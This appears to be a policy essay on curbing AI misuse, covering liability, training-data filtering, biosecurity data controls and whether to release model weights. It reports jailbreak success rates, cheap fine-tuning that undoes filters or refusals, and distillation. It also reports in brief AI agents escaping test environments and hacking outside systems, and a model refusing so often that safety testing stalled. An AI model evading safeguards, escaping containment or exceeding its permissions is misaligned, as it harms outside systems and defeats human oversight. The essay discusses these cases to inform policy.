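Leaks fell sharply even in the two states that kept their public funds, probably in large part because federal technical standards required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch to private insurance prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs.

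That figure assumes that without the switch Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect. Michigan's owners seem to have been quicker to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. Sites closed at much the same pace in both states, so the effect did not come from closing more sites. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because failing to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and state inspections were frequent.

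Victims in Michigan had the same right to sue before and after 1995, so the study shows the effect of insurers charging owners according to risk, not the effect of the underlying liability. The insurers could judge that risk from a tank's age, material and history of leaks, but nobody yet has equally simple and reliable signs that an AI model will help an attacker.

### Companies that cannot pay

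If judgment-proof companies take too little care, requiring them to insure against the harm they might do should reduce that harm. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this in Texas, where thousands of small companies drilled for oil and gas. A driller that went bankrupt could leave its wells unplugged, which risks polluting groundwater. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond. Most small drillers comply by buying an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, if they go out of business without cleaning up. Insurers charge more to companies with weak finances or poor safety records.

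Each driller had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month was close to random because it depended on when the company had first applied, so Boomhower could compare drillers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. The law pushed about 6 percent of producers out of business almost at once. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry during the year of the change, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth.

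The environmental effects were large. Departing companies abandoned 65 percent fewer wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by small drillers fell while those by large drillers barely changed. The theory predicts this pattern, because large companies already had enough to lose.

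The blowout figure is less certain than the figure for abandoned wells. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, and he measures the decline from June 2001, when the legislature had passed the law but drillers did not yet have to comply. Some drillers may have prepared early. He found that the state's other new drilling rules from those two years were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the change.

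Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells without a known or solvent owner in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that cleanup bonds in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Companies can also get rid of the liability by selling the well. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that the least valuable ones tended to pass to companies with less revenue. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands.

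Boomhower's 2015 dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes two earlier studies that found signs of the same behaviour. In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued that small firms multiplied in dangerous industries during the 1970s, just as courts were becoming stricter about slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens. In 2002, Anna Alberini and David Austin found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. Boomhower cautions that both studies compare industries, states or firms that may differ in other ways.

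Large companies can get a similar advantage by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that toxic emissions then rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control, since changes in their output did not explain the rise. A rule that made AI developers liable might encourage a rich company to leave its riskiest releases to a thinly funded subsidiary or partner, unless the law also held the parent liable or required insurance.

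### Certainty and severity of punishment

For deliberate wrongdoing, the closest evidence comes from criminology and broadly supports the estimates that Becker reported. van Rooij and Brownlee cite a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for the conclusion that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. They also cite two studies, from 1978 and 1991, which suggest that punishment starts to deter only once its likelihood passes a threshold between 25 and 40 percent, depending on the crime. Those studies compared arrest rates with crime rates, so they are weak evidence for an exact figure. If a threshold like that applied to people who misuse AI, though, occasional prosecutions would deter very little misuse.

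People's beliefs about the chance of punishment matter as much as the real chance, and those beliefs are often badly informed. Doctors in Texas, for example, feared lawsuits much more than doctors in Denmark did, but knew less about the law. A government that got better at tracing attacks would therefore also need potential attackers to hear about it.

Research on the death penalty provides the closest evidence on whether very severe punishment deters deliberate killing. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council, which Nagin chaired, concluded that the existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or does not affect the number of murders. Mass-casualty terrorism is far rarer than murder, so researchers are unlikely to get a clearer answer about whether severe punishment deters terrorists.

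A few experiments have tested the effects of damages and punishment more directly. In one laboratory game, students could claim damages from players who had harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not keep the players cooperating. Cooperation improved only when a claim was likely enough to succeed, or when damages were tripled. In a survey, about 700 first-year law students said how likely they would be to take various risks under different legal rules. The threat of criminal punishment made them considerably less willing to take the risks, but the threat of damages made little difference. Neither study involved people with much to lose or a cause to serve, so the results apply more to a careless employee at an AI company than to a terrorist.

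### Rare and deliberate attacks

None of these studies covered a rare, deliberate catastrophe, and their methods could not detect an effect on one. Yin and colleagues could detect the effect of private insurance because Michigan had well over a thousand leaks a year. Suppose catastrophic misuse has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, or about once in 500 years. A rule that cut the risk by a fifth would lower that to about once in 625 years, and nobody could detect the difference from the record.

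Researchers could study smaller incidents instead, but the rate of these may not rise and fall with the rate of the worst ones. Zabinski and Black found more injuries after states capped damages, but not more deaths. In Texas, however, serious accidents such as blowouts fell along with minor violations. This mildly supports Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, which depends on precautions against small incidents also preventing large ones. But the blowouts were accidents, so the result may not extend to deliberate misuse.

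Most of the studies also measure what happens when a legislature weakens liability that has existed for decades. American proposals for AI would instead strengthen liability, in an industry where courts have yet to decide the main questions. Strengthening liability may not make developers safer by as much as weakening it made hospitals in the five states less safe, particularly while developers cannot tell which precautions a court would expect.

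The evidence is most useful for predicting what AI developers would do. Precautions against theft of model weights or against users who get past a filter are business decisions about money and risk, like replacing an old tank. The research on tanks and wells suggests that compulsory insurance could improve those decisions, especially at companies that could not otherwise pay for the harm. Part of the improvement in Texas came from driving the worst drillers out of business. Closing a careless AI developer would help less if it had already released an open-weight model, because the copies would remain in use.

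We can learn much less from the research about attackers, who, unlike leaks, can go elsewhere when one developer stops them. The criminological findings are mostly about offenders who hope to escape punishment, so they cannot show how to deter someone who expects to die.

Apart from Boomhower's results, the clearest benefits here are changes of roughly 5 to 25 percent. A reduction of that size is well worth having for fuel leaks, which a state can clean up and try to prevent next time, but a 25 percent reduction in the risk of an engineered epidemic would leave three-quarters of that risk in place.

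## Restricting dangerous training data

A model cannot explain something it never learned, even to an attacker who has no money to lose and no fear of prison. A developer can filter dangerous material out of its training data, or whoever holds the material, such as a laboratory or a public database, can refuse to release it. Filtering affects only that developer's models, while withholding the data affects everyone who cannot get it elsewhere.

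### Filtering out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, some with text on dual-use biology and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which is small by current standards, and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The full filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search for terms that another language model picked out of 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into training. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, then checks the rest and removes those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge rather than ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

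O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In their strong version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total. In a weaker version, they used the classifier for the last eleventh of the training data, which nearly halved the share of documents removed at that stage.

The researchers measured the result with a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about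 as well as the unfiltered model.

The next test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the unwanted topics, over ten times more than the best alternatives tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke the alternatives but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This is useful because many businesses fine-tune open-weight models for harmless reasons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

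Still, 10,000 steps is not much work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 can almost certainly run thousands. A later study, with several authors from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that undoing the filter takes less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be harder. The harmless documents and tests used here cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The filter's protection may therefore depend largely on how hard the removed text is to find.

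Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost any text.

### Filtering out words

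Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects. Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models.

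A model can be trained to refuse questions about a topic that was filtered out of its training data. After the same training in refusing medical questions, models whose training data had the medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think this is because the filtered model only has to detect that a topic is unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

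Developers may be able to do more than filter data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and then, during the main training, repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, undoing both took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding documents full of false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and sometimes improved the model's scores on the unwanted topics.

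### What it costs to restore the lost ability

Biologists also use specialised models that learn from protein or gene sequences instead of text. These are usually open-weight and much smaller than the leading language models, so outsiders can alter them cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how cheaply this can be done in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models using ESM-2, a widely used design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

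Models trained without viral proteins were worse than unfiltered models at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences and, at the larger sizes, at predicting how mutations change viral proteins. They did about as well on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.20 in the unfiltered models but only 0.07 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both.

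In models with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the data) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent). But the effect varied between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting sequences, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. A filter that looks effective on average can therefore have almost no effect on a model's predictions about a particular virus.

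Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost less than 15 cents in computing, at the prices they used, for the two smallest sizes. It cost about $15 at 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. These figures exclude the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

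Undoing a filter could become expensive for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost between $47,000 and $79,000, which would stop many lone attackers but not a well-funded group. This estimate is rough because language models may behave differently from protein models. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. Part of the difference may be that Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size.

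### A commercial model with less hacking skill

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and trial-and-error practice tasks, but kept general coding. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking.

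*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of general coding, so the cuts probably had little effect on ordinary programmers.

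Moonshot met its own standard. The uncut version would have overtaken a competing open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test, but the released version did not. The public benefited less, because an attacker who wants the better hacking model can download DeepSeek's instead.

The case is also a weak test of filtering data from the start of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Any hacking knowledge K3 picked up in its first stage of training could remain in the new model, and an attacker might recover it with much less fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted.

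### Withholding the data

A developer who does not want to filter training data can ignore this research. Restricting access to the data would also affect that developer and anyone hoping to fine-tune a filtered model. More than 100 researchers called for such restrictions after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of data on pathogens and leave almost everything else open.

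In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. Each level from BDL-2 upward generally adds to the controls of the one below.

| | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
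| **BDL-1** | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, records of use, limits on download speed |
| **BDL-2** | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| **BDL-3** | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
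| **BDL-4** | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with extra checks such as facial recognition |

The scale runs from plain sequences up to experimental results that link a change in a virus to a change in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such results especially dangerous because it is hard to predict from genes alone how a virus will behave in a cell or an animal.

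In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data. Staff check the results before releasing them, and could refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records this way, but it does not train large AI models. Adding enough computing for that would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories can use. The system would not monitor ordinary users of AI models, but it would closely monitor researchers at the upper levels and even record how they type.

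An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the researchers could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing American policy for asking scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because different people will judge this differently. Their own definitions of the restricted levels use the same phrase. They accept that the Board would have to replace it with precise lists of virus families, types of data and quantities, and most of the practical difficulty lies in writing those lists.

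Two biological models provide some evidence that withholding data would work. Leaving many viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, made it much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but only slightly worse at other tasks. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without those of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and it did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans.

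Several researchers who proposed BDL later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. Nobody knows whether this restored all the ability lost to filtering, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison. The experiment is evidence against relying on a developer's filter when the data it removes is public. It also supports controlling the data, because the model needed the virus data to improve.

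### Data that is already public

Nobody can recall data that thousands of people have already copied. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees that trying to remove such data would probably fail and could harm public health work that depends on it. But most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet, so governments can still control access to it. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to new data.

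This reply is reasonable for abilities that require new experiments. Running them takes money, expertise and a laboratory, so their results are harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. Restricting new data offers no protection against what a model can already learn from public sequences, which were enough for Maiwald and colleagues to reverse their filter for under $80. The restrictions would also need to be international, because similar results published by one country would be available everywhere. Yassif adds that experts have not settled whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough or broader limits would be needed.

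### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker does not have to retrain a filtered model if they can paste in the material it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant abstract.

A model adds little for someone who has already found a short, clear passage and can read it unaided. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a non-expert holding the abstract. A model may help more with a long technical paper that a novice could not follow alone. A small model's success with abstracts does not show how much a stronger one could explain, but stronger models are usually better at working with unfamiliar text.

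O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining the filter with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on dangerous topics. The combined model resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the missing text in the prompt. A developer that hosts its model can also check what users paste in, and could give trusted users a separate database of the sensitive material without training the model on it. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, which strengthens the case for withholding the most dangerous data altogether, since users can't paste in results they have never seen.

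### When general skill is enough

A capable model might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material. The best evidence is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score on exploiting software flaws rose from 33.3 to 81 percent even though Moonshot had removed the cyber-related material from its new training. Much of the gain presumably came from general programming skill, because finding a software flaw depends partly on understanding code, and a model can run an attack on a test system to see whether it succeeds.

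The earlier K3, by contrast, was strong in general but weak at exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so those answers would have contained little on the subject. If that is right, missing data did hold K3 back, but only until the next version.

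In biology the missing data seems harder to replace. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they removed some virus families, models generally did not make up for the loss by learning from the remaining families. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, partly made up for the missing data. It raised the correlation between the model's predictions and measured effects in viral proteins from 0.14 to 0.21. The unfiltered model's correlation was still 0.09 higher after the same fine-tuning.

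Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow, without the experimental results that the upper levels of their scheme protect. If larger models can do this for more traits, the levels would have to change, and restricting sequences more tightly would affect far more scientists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes a more general problem, which is that researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities. Until they do, developers have to test a filtered model rather than assume that filtering made it safe.

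### Sharing data during an outbreak

Restrictions on virus data could also slow the response to a natural epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the BDL proposal to early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were using shared data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even the genome would fit the definition of BDL-1, because the virus infects humans.

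Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and would lift the restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and a delay of even a few weeks could have led to many deaths. An automatic rule would be faster. It could, for example, open the data as soon as a health agency reported an unfamiliar virus spreading between people. However, potential attackers would get the data at the same time, and it would stay public after the outbreak ended.

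## Restricting model weights

Controls on training data can only limit what future models learn. Once a developer has trained a model with a dangerous capability, anyone with a copy of the weights has that capability.

Weights are expensive to create but cheap to copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Running a copy can also be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A group that obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense that keeps most people out of AI development. It can also train away the model's refusals, although this is less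 useful if the developer filtered the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

A developer can't take back model weights once it has published them, so it has a reason to wait if it would learn more about the model's dangers in the meantime. Suppose publication is worth $100 million a month to the public, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would do $100 billion of harm. Three more months of testing would cost $300 million in lost benefits. If the tests were certain to find the ability, they would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, and the delay would be worthwhile. If they had only a one in five chance of finding it, they would prevent $200 million, and the developer should publish now.

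### From open release to internal use

Open release lets anyone download the weights from the first day, which gives outsiders the most freedom to study the model and compete with its maker. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's help. But open release does almost nothing to prevent misuse, since an attacker will ignore a licence that forbids it, and the publisher's legal exposure is uncertain.

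Under delayed release, the developer publishes the weights after giving defenders a head start. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. A short delay does little harm to researchers and competitors, but it also offers little protection, because many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security fix. Once the weights are released, attackers have everything an immediate release would have given them.

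Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's machines, and how much misuse it prevents depends on the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The paper was published for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Other hosted models are easier to defeat than Claude. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company that hosts its model can at least fix such a weakness for every user. But outside researchers cannot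 examine or alter the model's insides, and customers must send their data to the provider and accept its prices and changes.

Release to selected partners narrows access further. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from start to finish by itself. The company offered the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found ways to escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and that older automated testing is very poor at finding these.

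Limiting a model to invited partners disadvantages everyone else. A hospital or small software firm cannot use the best tool to check its systems, and outside researchers have to rely on what the developer and its partners choose to publish. The developer must check who its partners are, and should give them hosted access instead of copies, which can leak, as Meta's Llama did after the company sent the weights to researchers.

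If a developer keeps a model for internal use only, no customer can misuse it or copy its answers. But outsiders cannot test the developer's claims about it unless invited, and only the developer benefits commercially. Defenders also get no warning, so they will have had no time to prepare if a rival publishes a similar model four months later. An internal model can also do damage without anyone misusing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

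### Theft and leaks

Any restriction on weights fails if somebody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. But they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

Bengio and colleagues note that intruders have already broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Some developers have committed to guarding their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Insiders are especially hard to guard against because an employee with legitimate access to the weights would not need to break in.

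The effect of a theft depends on who steals the weights. A criminal might sell them or post them online, which would be like an open release that the developer never intended. A foreign government would more likely keep them secret, which would limit their spread. But the public might then never hear of the theft, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Training on a model's answers

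A rival can copy much of a hosted model's ability through distillation, without touching its weights. Outsiders find this hard to prove. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

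A distilled model learns only from what the original model will answer, which may be why Moonshot's K3 was weak at hacking. But a developer can add the missing skill later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This kind of training does not require another company's model. Distillation therefore weakens the restriction mainly by giving rivals general skill sooner.

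A developer can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer may ask or by looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, though the second method requires more surveillance of users.

### Rivals who catch up

A restriction on one company's weights also stops working when somebody else builds an equally capable model and publishes its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long this takes by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

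The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. Hacking ability seems to take longer to spread. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, and in October Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gave a similar estimate for GLM-5.3.

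| | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raschka, December 2026** | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| **Epoch AI, January to May 2026** | General | Leading models of the period | 4 months on average |
| **AISI, July 2026** | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| **Barry, October 2026** | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures could understate the true lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before launching it, the developer's real lead is three months longer.

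Two models can also differ greatly in ability despite a short lag between them. GLM-5.2 came out only ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it scored 21 percent on CAISI's test of building exploits, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

Restricting weights therefore provides only temporary protection, probably for between three months and a year. Suppose free access to some capability adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, or $2 billion of expected harm a year. Withholding the weights for four months avoids about $670 million of that. If defenders use those months to halve the remaining risk, they avoid a further $1 billion of expected harm every year afterwards. Most of the benefit comes from what defenders do with the time, which is a good reason to prefer release to selected partners over internal use only.

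A single country cannot extend the delay much by banning open releases or restricting exports of weights. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on American releases would have left attackers free to download Kimi, the stronger model. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

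Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that restricting weights gives a few companies control over a technology that everyone will come to depend on. People who hold the weights can adapt a model to needs that no large company would find profitable, and nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Hospitals and law firms can run an open-weight model without sending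 private records to anyone.

Open release also lowers prices and helps safety research. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Some of AISI's research on making models easier to understand requires access to weights.

For misuse, the most important argument against restricting weights is that defenders need capable models too. Every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, but a developer can invite only some of them into a partner programme, and hosted models may refuse to help the rest. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a non-profit, could not finish testing its hacking ability. A hospital checking its own network might meet the same refusals. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Hugging Face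 used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

Supporters also insist on measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools. If attackers can download a model that is nearly as good, withholding another prevents very little harm and denies honest users all its benefits. This is a fair demand, and Moonshot applied a version of it when it kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score below that of DeepSeek's model.

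A marginal risk test compares each release with a baseline that rises with every release. If ten releases each add 5 percent to the existing risk, the total rises by 63 percent, though every developer can truthfully say that it added little. Regulators could avoid this by measuring each release against what attackers could do on a fixed date. The test also offers little reassurance when a developer is the first to publish weights with a new dangerous capability, because until then attackers could reach that capability only through a hosted model with safeguards, if at all.

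### What happened after GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best test of these arguments so far, because its weights gave everyone the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had limited to selected partners in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing, over a month after the release, that little seemed to have changed. On this view, even an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have caused more hacking but no step change in risk. A surge of critical flaws in widely used software followed in October, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and expects a costly period of repair.

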